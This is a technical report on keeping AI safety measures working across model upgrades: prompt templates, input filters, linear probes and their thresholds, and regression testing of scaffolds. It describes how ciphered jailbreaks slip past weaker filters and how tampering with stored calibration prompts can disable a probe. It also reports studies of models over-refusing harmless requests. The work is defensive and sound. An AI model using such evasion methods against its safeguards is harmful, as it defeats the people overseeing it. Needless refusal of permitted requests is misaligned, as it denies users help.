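| Study | What the prompt added | Test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One worked example | AIME 2025 | Down about 6–16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three worked examples | AIME 2025 | Down by up to 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three worked examples | GPQA Diamond | Down 4–8% |
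| Ariel and colleagues | "Let's think step by step" (Qwen4-Max) | MATH-500 | +2.7 or +16.0 points |
| Ariel and colleagues | Five examples with answers only (29-model average) | GSM8K | −5.67 or +2.87 points |
| *Few-Shot Degradation* | Examples | News | +23.9 points |
| *Few-Shot Degradation* | Examples | Legal text | +3.4 points |

For each problem, Wang and colleagues found the most similar solved problems in a large collection and included them with their full reasoning. Even with these good examples, accuracy fell on every model in both tests. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied the example's steps. In one case, the example was to find the smallest difference between two numbers made from the digits 1 to 8. The new problem used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22, and the model applied a rule of thumb from the example that had nothing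 to do with divisibility.

A safety prompt could fail in the same way. If the bank's example shows the model refusing to reveal a husband's balance to his wife, a model that copies it might refuse a wife who asks about the couple's joint account. The examples still helped when Wang and colleagues had the model turn an example into general advice and then solve the problem without seeing the example. Accuracy was then higher than with no examples.

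The paired figures from Ariel and colleagues come from two ways of measuring accuracy without the step-by-step prompt. In one, the researchers asked the model for only its final answer. In the other, they prefilled the start of the answer and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, by 2.7 points by the first measure and 16.0 by the second. When asked for only the answer, the model still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions. In a sample of its long replies across the study's maths tests, every one contained a reasoning step.

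The score without the prompt therefore already included much of the benefit of reasoning. The gain was small because the prompt had become redundant for Qwen4-Max, although reasoning itself still helped a lot. GPT-5 had a similarly small gain from a step-by-step prompt in Khan's maths test.

As a side effect, the examples with bare answers cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%, because the models imitated the short answers and mostly stopped writing out their reasoning. Many prompt evaluators use examples of this form, a message followed by a one-word verdict. Such examples might discourage a model without a separate thinking stage from working through a difficult message.

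Examples still help some models with some tasks. In *Few-Shot Degradation*, only one of ten models with valid results did worse with examples on the news task, and two of ten did worse on the legal one. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that corrupting the examples in a maths prompt barely affected Qwen2.5 models, especially the largest, which suggests they were ignoring the examples. Anthropic says that worked examples shape how Claude thinks, but that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. OpenAI advises against prescribing steps to GPT-5.5 unless the exact path matters. It often does matter in safety. For example, a bank has to confirm who is asking before it reveals a balance.

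None of these studies measured safety. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) is a closer match because it tested how well models obey explicit constraints in an instruction. Asking models to reason first made them worse at this and reduced their attention to the constraints while they answered. Attention fell more, on average, in the cases where reasoning made compliance worse. A safety policy is also a list of constraints, so more reasoning may not improve compliance with it, although the study did not test safety rules.

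### Better judgement and a cleaner record

A deployer might still welcome the change. Anthropic argues that thinking lets a model try an approach, check it and abandon it if it fails, while a model answering in one pass has to get everything right the first time. The summary of the reasoning also arrives in its own field, so the software no longer has to cut the reasoning out of the answer or risk showing it to a customer.

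The argument about judgement is plausible for hard cases, and the 16-point gain for Qwen4-Max shows how much it can matter to give a model room to reason. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that models could match or beat their usual results without the thinking stage, but only as they made more attempts at each problem, where one success was enough. That scoring doesn't apply to a prompt evaluator, which can't count only its best attempt.

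A more practical worry is that the model controls how long it thinks. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count references. In one conversation it thought for under five seconds and got the number wrong, and in another it thought for about 400 seconds and got it right. A request that looks routine but isn't could get too little thinking. The bank's old template at least required the model to write something about every rule, however easy the request seemed. With built-in thinking, the bank can raise the effort setting instead. At high effort and above, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, but no setting guarantees that it considers all five rules.

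The claim about the record is weaker. With prompted reasoning, the bank had the model's exact words, could search them, and could see when the model had skipped a rule, although those words were never a transcript of how the model reached its answer. The summary may describe better reasoning, but another model chose what to include, so when a rule is missing, the compliance officer can't tell whether the summary left it out or the reasoning never covered it.

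## Filters and detectors fitted to an earlier model

Many deployers also screen messages with a filter or detector separate from the main model. When a bank moves its chatbot to a new model, a classifier that reads only the customers' messages still gives each message the same score, but the new model may be able to interpret messages that the classifier can't. If a detector reads the main model's internal states, its scores change with the model, but its threshold is still the one the deployer set for the old model.

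### A filter that understands less than the model

In an early account of this gap in ability, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that a model gains many skills from its huge initial training text, while safety training covers a much narrower range of requests. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand requests in one common encoding, which kept it safe by accident. GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to about a third of 32 encoded requests, compared with one of the 32 in plain text.

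Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called "safety-capability parity". A filter built on a weaker model cannot flag text it cannot read, and they expected the gap between filter and model to widen as models gained new skills. They did not test any filters, so this part of the paper was a prediction.

Upgrading a model may make its filter less effective, even if the filter itself hasn't changed. Suppose neither a bank's filter nor its old model can read a certain cipher. A harmful request in that cipher passes the filter, and the old model replies that it doesn't understand. The new model can read the cipher, so it answers the request. Tests of the filter alone would show no change.

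*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gave the argument a mathematical form. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computing time to open. An attacker could lock a harmful instruction inside one. A model that computes for long enough can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't even tell that the prompt contains a puzzle. Assuming such puzzles exist, for some models no significantly faster filter can separate these prompts from harmless ones.

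Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof is contrived. The theorem rules out a guarantee that fast filters can protect every possible model, but it does not show how often filters fail in practice. A filter as powerful as the model would avoid the limit, but the deployer would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

Tests on real filters have had mixed results. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies. Fairoze and colleagues wrote prompts that the main model could decipher but a limited filter could not, and these got past four commercial systems and 14 open filters. Xin and colleagues ran jailbreaks through complete systems with filters on both inputs and outputs, and found that at least one filter caught nearly all of them. The two results are compatible because Fairoze and colleagues designed their prompts to exploit the gap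 in ability between the filter and the main model.

A filter sometimes misses an attack that it can read. Zhang and colleagues gave two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, 100 harmful requests in 19 disguises and looked for signs of the harmful content in the filters' internal states. With real ciphers, neither filter blocked more than two requests in 100, and the researchers could not establish whether either had decoded any of the content. When the disguise was only invisible characters inserted into the text, both filters blocked most requests. But each let through seven or eight in 100 whose harmful content was present in its internal states. More training in classifying requests might fix those misses, but a filter that can't read a cipher must either learn to read it or have the text decoded first.

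### Small filters that guard strong models

The best evidence that a small filter can protect a stronger model is Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, helped guard the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. None found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. On real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests.

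Several advantages offset the small model's lack of ability. It reads the main model's answer along with the request, and a disguised request often becomes recognisable once the main model starts to answer. It also has to recognise only one kind of danger. Disguises also make the main model less useful to the attacker. One disguise that Cunningham and colleagues measured cut Claude Opus 4's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

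These results come from the company that built the system, and an earlier version did less well. Expert testers working outside the reward programme found general ways around it, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The filter and the model it guarded came from the same generation, so the experiment shows that a small filter can work, but not whether an older filter can protect a newer model.

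In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared three sizes of filter by giving three Gemini 2.5 models the same instructions for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Model used as filter | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 25.5% |
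| Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 6.7% |

Flash Lite, the smallest model, missed more than half of the attacks buried in long prompts, the kind of gap Wei and colleagues predicted. But Pro, the most capable, missed more attacks than Flash while flagging fewer harmless questions. On short prompts, the two separated attacks from harmless questions almost equally well, with a discriminability of about 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro. With these instructions, Pro was mainly less likely to flag anything. A deployer who upgraded the filter from Flash to Pro and kept the same instructions would have let more attacks through.

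A filter that sees only the request has less information to judge by. Llama Guard 2, for example, detected 71.6% of one type of attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) used models with at most a billion parameters to draft answers, which the filter read before the request reached the main model. Attacks written for a large model often work on small ones too, so a harmful draft can expose the attack. The drafts cut the share of missed attacks by 32.4% on average, though the effect varied widely, and accuracy on harmless requests stayed at 98%. The method depends on the small models understanding the request, so it would probably not help with a cipher that only the main model can read.

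A filter's age can matter more than its size. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained a filter with 1.7 billion parameters over six rounds as new threats appeared. On those threats, it beat fixed filters with up to 9 billion parameters. This is partly unsurprising, since the researchers had generated training data for each threat. Several of them also work for Sangfor, which sells the filter. Even so, a deployer who replaces an old filter with a larger one of the same age may miss the newest attacks.

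An upgrade can also change how people use the system. If the bank's new model is much better at Turkish, more customers may write in Turkish, and the old filter may work less well on those requests. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters that judge an agent's actions by translating the user's request while keeping the action the same. Most of the small and open filters changed some verdicts. With one Turkish instruction, the filter TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of actions to blocking 92%. After translation, small filters tended to miss dangerous actions, while mid-sized filters blocked too many harmless actions.

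### Detectors that read the model's internal states

A linear probe avoids much of the gap in ability because it uses the main model's own understanding of the text. The probe takes the list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes for a token, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the list for prompt x, often averaged over the prompt's tokens, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The deployer fits the weights on prompts labelled harmful or harmless so that harmful prompts tend to score higher, then chooses a threshold T, as with any other detector.

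Probes add little computation because they read activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In their tests, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped almost as many attacks as the filter based on Haiku 4.5, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

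The drawback of a probe is that it is fitted to one model's internal representations, as is the numerical prompt that Zheng and colleagues trained. It can't run on a new model whose representations have a different length, so the deployer has to fit a new one. If the length is the same, the old probe runs without an error, even if its scores no longer measure what they did.

Researchers usually check an old probe with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) used AUROC to test frozen probes after 12 kinds of update to two small open models. Compressing a model lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private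 information were the most fragile, and those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sounded unsafe were the most stable.

Probes can also keep working after large changes to a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that distillation turned the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, while the old probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.011. But AUROC measures only how well the probe's scores rank the prompts, so it doesn't show whether a deployer's old threshold still works.

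### One threshold, 16 updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether a probe's threshold still works after a model update. They fitted probes to the older model in each of 16 pairs of public models and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. Repeating two of the updates with a second set of prompts brought the total to 18 cases. They counted a case as over-flagging if the false-positive rate at least doubled, and as under-flagging if it fell by half or more.

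In the first phase, the threshold over-flagged in eight of nine cases. In the second, it over-flagged in two of nine and under-flagged in one. The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that update, which was its largest change in any of the 18 cases. A bank with 100,000 harmless messages a day would go from about 1,000 false alarms to about 15,000. The table shows five of the other updates.

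| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base versions | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
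| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first two rows use one set of prompts and the other three use another, so detection rates can't be compared across the two groups. Whenever the probe over-flagged, it also caught more harmful prompts. The second Mistral update is more dangerous. It nearly eliminated false alarms, which a deployer might welcome, but it also halved the number of harmful prompts the probe caught.

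Innocent requests that sound dangerous cause many of the extra false alarms. Shire and Kim used a standard set of 250 such requests. After the first Mistral update, a probe on a middle layer flagged 48% of them, up from 5.3%.

The findings show the effect of changing the model more than the effect of making it stronger. Six of the updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, and five were successive stages in training the same model. Most of the rest were minor version changes. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 was a clearer upgrade, and the false-positive rate hardly changed. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

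The difference between the phases is also hard to interpret. In the first phase, even the instruction-tuned models were given plain text without their chat templates, which few deployers would do, while in the second they were given text in their templates. In both second-phase cases of over-flagging, the input text changed along with the model. One new version added a default system message, and the other switched from plain text to a chat template. Neither case over-flagged when Shire and Kim took the probe's input from the last token instead of averaging over the user's message, but they had also reselected the layer.

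Safety training may throw off a probe's false-positive rate more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. On a logarithmic scale, the false-positive rate's average distance from its target was between 5.4 and 7 times as large after the safety training as after the instruction training. They ran each kind of training only once, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, an update that makes a model safer by default could also be one of the most likely to disrupt its detector.

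### How the rate moves while the ranking stays

If the scores of harmless prompts roughly follow a normal curve, two numbers determine the false-positive rate:

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

μ is the mean score of harmless prompts, σ is their standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given point. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean at a rate of 1%, but 1.03 above it at a rate of 15.12%. If the spread stayed the same, the mean harmless score rose by about 1.3 standard deviations.

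The same shift does proportionally more damage when the threshold is stricter:

| Target rate | Distance of threshold above mean | Distance after a shift of 1.3 | New rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.34 | 36.5% | 7 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.03 | 15.2% | 15 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.79 | 3.7% | 37 times |

This matters because companies often want very few false alarms. During development, Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Shire and Kim found the same pattern in their test. The threshold over-flagged in ten of the 18 cases with a 1% target, and in five when they repeated the test with a 5% target.

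A shift alone does not fit the first Mistral update perfectly. According to the table, the shift should have raised a 5% rate to 36.5%, but the measured rate rose only to roughly 25%. The spread or shape of the scores must have changed too. A wider spread can raise the rate even if the mean stays the same. With a 1% target, a 50% increase in σ puts the threshold 1.55 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33, which raises the rate to about 6%.

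Before they had any scores from the second phase, Shire and Kim predicted that the mean and the spread together would explain most of the change. They adjusted the old scores to the new mean and spread and calculated the resulting rate. It came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the mean. Many of those rates had barely moved, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved substantially, the figures were 77% with both adjustments and 41% with only the mean.

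The ranking stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts shift along with those of harmless ones. If every score rises by the same amount, each harmful prompt that outscored a harmless one still does, and AUROC doesn't change. The first Mistral update came close to this. The share of harmful prompts above the threshold rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, a shift of about 1.1 of their own standard deviations if their scores also follow a normal curve. The probe still separated the two groups almost as well as before, but the threshold was now in the wrong place.

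A check based on AUROC will therefore miss most of these failures. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria, under which a probe is stale if its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or fallen below 0.70. None of the 18 cases met them. Across all the layers tested in the first phase, the criteria caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Putting the new mean and spread of stored harmless prompts into the formula caught 91.8%, with false alarms in about a tenth of the unaffected cases. Counting how many stored prompts now exceeded the threshold worked about as well.

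### Resetting the threshold

The repair is simple if the deployer has kept the harmless prompts that set the original threshold. The deployer runs them through the new model, scores them with the old probe, and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them. Nobody has to label anything or refit the probe. Resetting the threshold with 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine first-phase cases.

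Resetting the threshold does not restore the old detection rate. After the first Mistral update, the frozen threshold caught 79.1% of harmful prompts but also produced all those false alarms. The new threshold caught 35.1%, slightly fewer than the 39.6% caught with the old model and threshold. A deployer who needs better detection has to accept more false alarms or fit a better probe.

Another possible repair converts the new model's internal states back into the form the old probe was trained on. Duan found that, judged by AUROC, this fixed all 111 stale probes that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions, the false-positive rate often stayed well off target. With one version, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates and fine-tuned models they tested. A deployer who uses this method still has to check the threshold.

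The stored prompts have to be harmless and resemble the harmless messages that the system receives. Recent traffic could be used instead, but it contains some attacks. One method assumes that the same share of traffic should be flagged before and after the update. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts in the traffic from 1% to 5%, this method set the threshold too high, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts in the main set.

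Someone who can tamper with the stored prompts can do more damage. A 1% target on 1,000 prompts allows about ten to score above the threshold. If an attacker slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores, they take up all ten places, and the new threshold ends up above every harmless prompt and almost every harmful one. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The bank should therefore restrict who can change the stored set. It can also test the probe on a separate, secret set of labelled harmful prompts, because testing on harmless prompts alone would show a low false-positive rate without revealing the failure.

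## Testing a safety scaffold again after an upgrade

Testing a whole scaffold takes more work than resetting a detector's threshold, because the scaffold's parts affect one another and the result depends on how the deployer asks the questions and scores the answers. If the test method changes along with the model, the safety score can change a lot even though the system is as safe as before.

### Misleading test results

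*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measures how much the test method matters. It tested six models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each directly and inside three scaffolds. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. The main study has 60,112 scored answers from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, common misconceptions, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

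In a separate experiment, five of the models answered the same questions once with a list of possible answers and once in their own words. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers. Gringras calculated the differences before rounding.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
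| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format raised scores on the three safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another model graded the open-ended ones, so the differences may partly reflect the grading. Scores fell on MMLU, which makes it less likely that the grader was lenient in general but doesn't rule that out. A deployer who tested the old model in one format and the new model in the other could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the upgrade.

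The three scaffolds organise a model's work, and only one, which adds a critic, is meant to make the model safer. Two lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce has the model split a task into parts, work on each part separately and then combine the results. On multiple-choice questions, the model usually left the answer options out of the parts. Gringras traced 150 questions, half of which showed signs of answer options, and found such signs in only 8 of the 423 parts. The model therefore worked on an open question and received the options again only at the end.

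Gringras then added the options to every part and tested 200 questions about bias and misconceptions again.

| Model | Safe answers, used directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The remaining losses, between 1.5 and 10.5 points, could have several causes. The refusal test had no options, so missing options can't explain why Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe requests when used directly but only 83.2% under map-reduce. A company whose agent chooses from lists would suffer the full loss.

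Across the study, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. But a scaffold's average effect can be small because large effects cancel out. On sycophancy, map-reduce cut the share of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Gringras built the test software with Opus 4.6, which may have favoured that model, but the average loss under map-reduce was still 5.6 points with Opus 4.6 excluded.

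Software errors can change scores more than any of these effects. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's earlier account of the project, describes a bug in the program that extracted multiple-choice answers. The bug created a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark, but the scores looked normal enough to pass without a check. Gringras found it by reading the raw answers next to their scores. Gringras also describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same maths test and got different results. The institutes traced the difference to how they had read the answers and how long they had let the answers run.

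### Four runs on the same prompts

The basic test runs the old and new models, each with and without the scaffold. Comparing the four runs shows whether a change in safety comes from the model itself or from a change in how much the scaffold helps. All four runs should use the same prompts, length limits and scoring program.

Providers retire old models, so a deployer should save the old model's answers while that model is still available. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied prompts for detecting toxic text and found that updates to a hosted model could make the results worse and change which prompt design worked best.

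The test prompts have to include harmless requests. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber chose a model for the filter that guards its customer-facing agents. The filter approved 11% of a general set of attacks with the smallest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, and 15% with the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. A test with only attacks would have favoured the small model, but that model also blocked 51% of the most frequent customer requests, while the large one blocked practically none.

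Uber requires each change to its filter to pass tests on three sets of examples: clear cases that the filter must always get right, attacks and difficult cases, and a sample of real traffic. Pal and colleagues also keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those used to test it, since a fix will usually work on the cases that inspired it.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of prompts and on a fresh set that reflects how requests have changed. The permanent set shows whether the system still handles old cases correctly. The fresh set should include attacks developed against the new model, because old attacks can make it look safer than it is, as they did with Gemini 2.5.

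A change in uplift is harder to measure than a change in total safety because it combines four scores. With 1,000 prompts and scores near 80%, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the change in uplift has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a change smaller than about 5 points could be due to chance. Using the same prompts in every run usually reduces the error.

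A small test can also show "no significant difference" when there is a real loss. Gringras guarded against this by setting a 2-point margin in advance and checking whether the whole confidence interval for the average change fell within it. The critic scaffold passed, with an average loss between about 0.3 and 1.4 points. But the scaffold lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8, so deployers have to apply the margin to the model they will use.

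### Removing rules one at a time

The four runs show whether the scaffold still helps, but not which parts of it do. If a system prompt contains 20 safety rules, the deployer can run the new model with all 20, and then 20 more times, leaving out a different rule each time. If safety falls without a rule, the rule still helps. If safety stays the same and the model refuses fewer harmless requests, the rule is probably doing more harm than good.

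Each rule needs test prompts that it should apply to and test prompts that it shouldn't. For the pharmacy's rule about doses, these would be questions about fatal amounts and questions about the directions on a packet. A general safety benchmark might not include either kind.

Gringras ran a similar experiment on instructions to review an answer. Each version of the scaffold made the same four calls to the model and differed only in wording. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the drop came on questions that the passage clearly answered, to which the models now often replied that they could not tell. With minimal instructions, every model's accuracy changed by less than 4 points, so the strict wording caused the loss rather than the extra calls.

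Deployers can test larger components in the same way. Pal and colleagues first gave their filter only a list of permitted topics, then added a list of forbidden ones. The second list cut the share of bad messages that the filter approved from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages that it blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. They judged the list of permitted topics better on its own, though a company whose agent can move money might reasonably choose to use both lists.

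If two rules cover the same danger, removing either one changes nothing because the other still works. Both can therefore look useless, and a deployer who deletes both loses the protection. It is safer to delete one rule and test again before considering the next.

Repeated comparisons also produce false alarms. If none of the 20 rules matters and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. A deployer should therefore confirm any surprising result on new prompts. Missing a real effect is more dangerous, because a rule against a rare disaster may show no effect in any test of practical size.

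### Unreadable answers, refusals and fallbacks

A single safety score combines failures that need different repairs, so the deployer should first count unreadable answers, refusals and fallbacks separately. Under map-reduce, the share of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers that Gringras's software could not read rose from 0.3% to 5.7%. Map-reduce lowered safety by 14.7 points if those answers count as unsafe, and by 10.7 points if they are left out. For Gemini 3 Pro in one of the other scaffolds, leaving out the unreadable answers changed a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6. Counting them as unsafe shows how the whole system performs, while leaving them out comes closer to showing the model's own judgement.

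Refusals are easy to miscount. Gringras first detected them by searching for keywords, then switched to having Gemini 3 Flash read the answers. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings, partly because it counted long explanations as partial compliance.

Counting refusals as safe answers can also hide what changed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases on a scale that put refusals in the least harmful category. The newer GPT and Claude models refused far less by default than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more, so a lower harm score for the Qwen model could reflect extra refusals instead of better answers.

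Some refusals may not come from the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 prompts about biological research. Of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that these refusals depend more on Anthropic's interface than on the model. When they tried other system prompts with 36 of the research prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. If a refusal persists after a deployer has removed every safety rule, rewriting the rules is unlikely to help.

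A yes/no count also misses partial refusals. Nine of 18 models in the same study often expressed reservations about the riskiest prompts and then helped anyway. Weidener and colleagues also included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed that check. Without such prompts, a deployer might mistake a system that never refuses for one that is well calibrated.

An upgrade can also make refusals less selective. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier Opus versions on a measure of how well refusals separate risky prompts from harmless ones, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

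The deployer needs to record which model wrote each answer, because a fallback model may have replaced the one being tested. Gringras initially reported that Gemini gave independent answers to only 6.0% of the sycophancy questions, but later dropped all 2,000 Gemini records on those questions because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro. After an upgrade, the same mistake could give a deployer a full set of test results for the wrong model.

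### Repeated runs

In ordinary software, a regression test checks whether a program still produces the same output after a change. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) questions whether this works for language models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Ma and colleagues add that a prompt may have several correct answers and that small changes to the prompt can change the result. A scaffold test therefore has to run each prompt more than once and judge whether each answer is acceptable.

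Suppose a system fails a prompt one time in five, both before and after the upgrade. If the deployer runs each version once, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the old one passes and the new one fails. That would look like a regression although nothing had changed. To find out how often chance alone produces different results, the deployer can run the old system twice and count the prompts on which the two runs differ.

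Running each version five times gives a much clearer answer. If nothing has changed, the chance that the old version passes all five runs and the new one fails all five is at most about one in 1,000. Weidener and colleagues ran every prompt five times for each model. If five runs of everything would cost too much, a deployer can run every prompt once and repeat only those whose result changed.

### The paired test

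Now suppose the deployer gives 1,000 prompts to the old and new systems, both with the scaffold, and gets these results:

| | New system passes | New system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system passes** | 880 | 20 |
| **Old system fails** | 8 | 92 |

The old system passes 900 prompts and the new one 888, a net loss of 12. To check whether chance could explain this, an exact paired test looks only at the 28 prompts whose result changed. If the upgrade made no difference overall, each of those was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, is:

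p = 2 × [C(28, 20) + C(28, 21) + … + C(28, 28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036

Here C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 28. A result this uneven would occur by chance about 3.6% of the time, so the loss is probably real. An ordinary comparison of 90.0% with 88.8% ignores that both systems answered the same prompts. It gives p ≈ 0.38, and the deployer would probably have dismissed the loss on that basis.

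### Regressions hidden by an average

The new system fails 20 prompts that the old one handled correctly, so the net loss of 12 understates the damage. If the new system had newly passed 20 other prompts instead of eight, both systems would have scored exactly 90.0% and the paired test would have shown no difference, despite the 20 regressions.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such cases negative flips and measure their rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. In the example, that is 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. On 164 programming problems, each of five updates to small open models turned between 10 and 17 correct answers into wrong ones. The old models had solved at most 125 of the problems, so every update lost at least 8% of the old model's correct answers.

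Gringras found that an even larger share of results changed on a control test of facts about AI. Under map-reduce, 30.9% changed, but the average moved by only 0.8 points.

Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that could predict which answers an update would break. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and for code, comparing the probabilities the two models assigned to the same answer helped more often. No signal worked best everywhere, and most deployers of hosted models can't see the internal data that these methods need. Where a signal works, Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest requests back to the old model, which means keeping it running.

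A deployer should read each regression, because some are more serious than others. The company may accept the 20 regressions if they are needless refusals of small talk, but it should stop the release if they are all responses that tell users fatal doses, whatever the p-value. For this reason, Abbas and colleagues recommend reporting failures by severity and setting a fixed limit on the probability of the worst kinds.

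### When a test finds no failures

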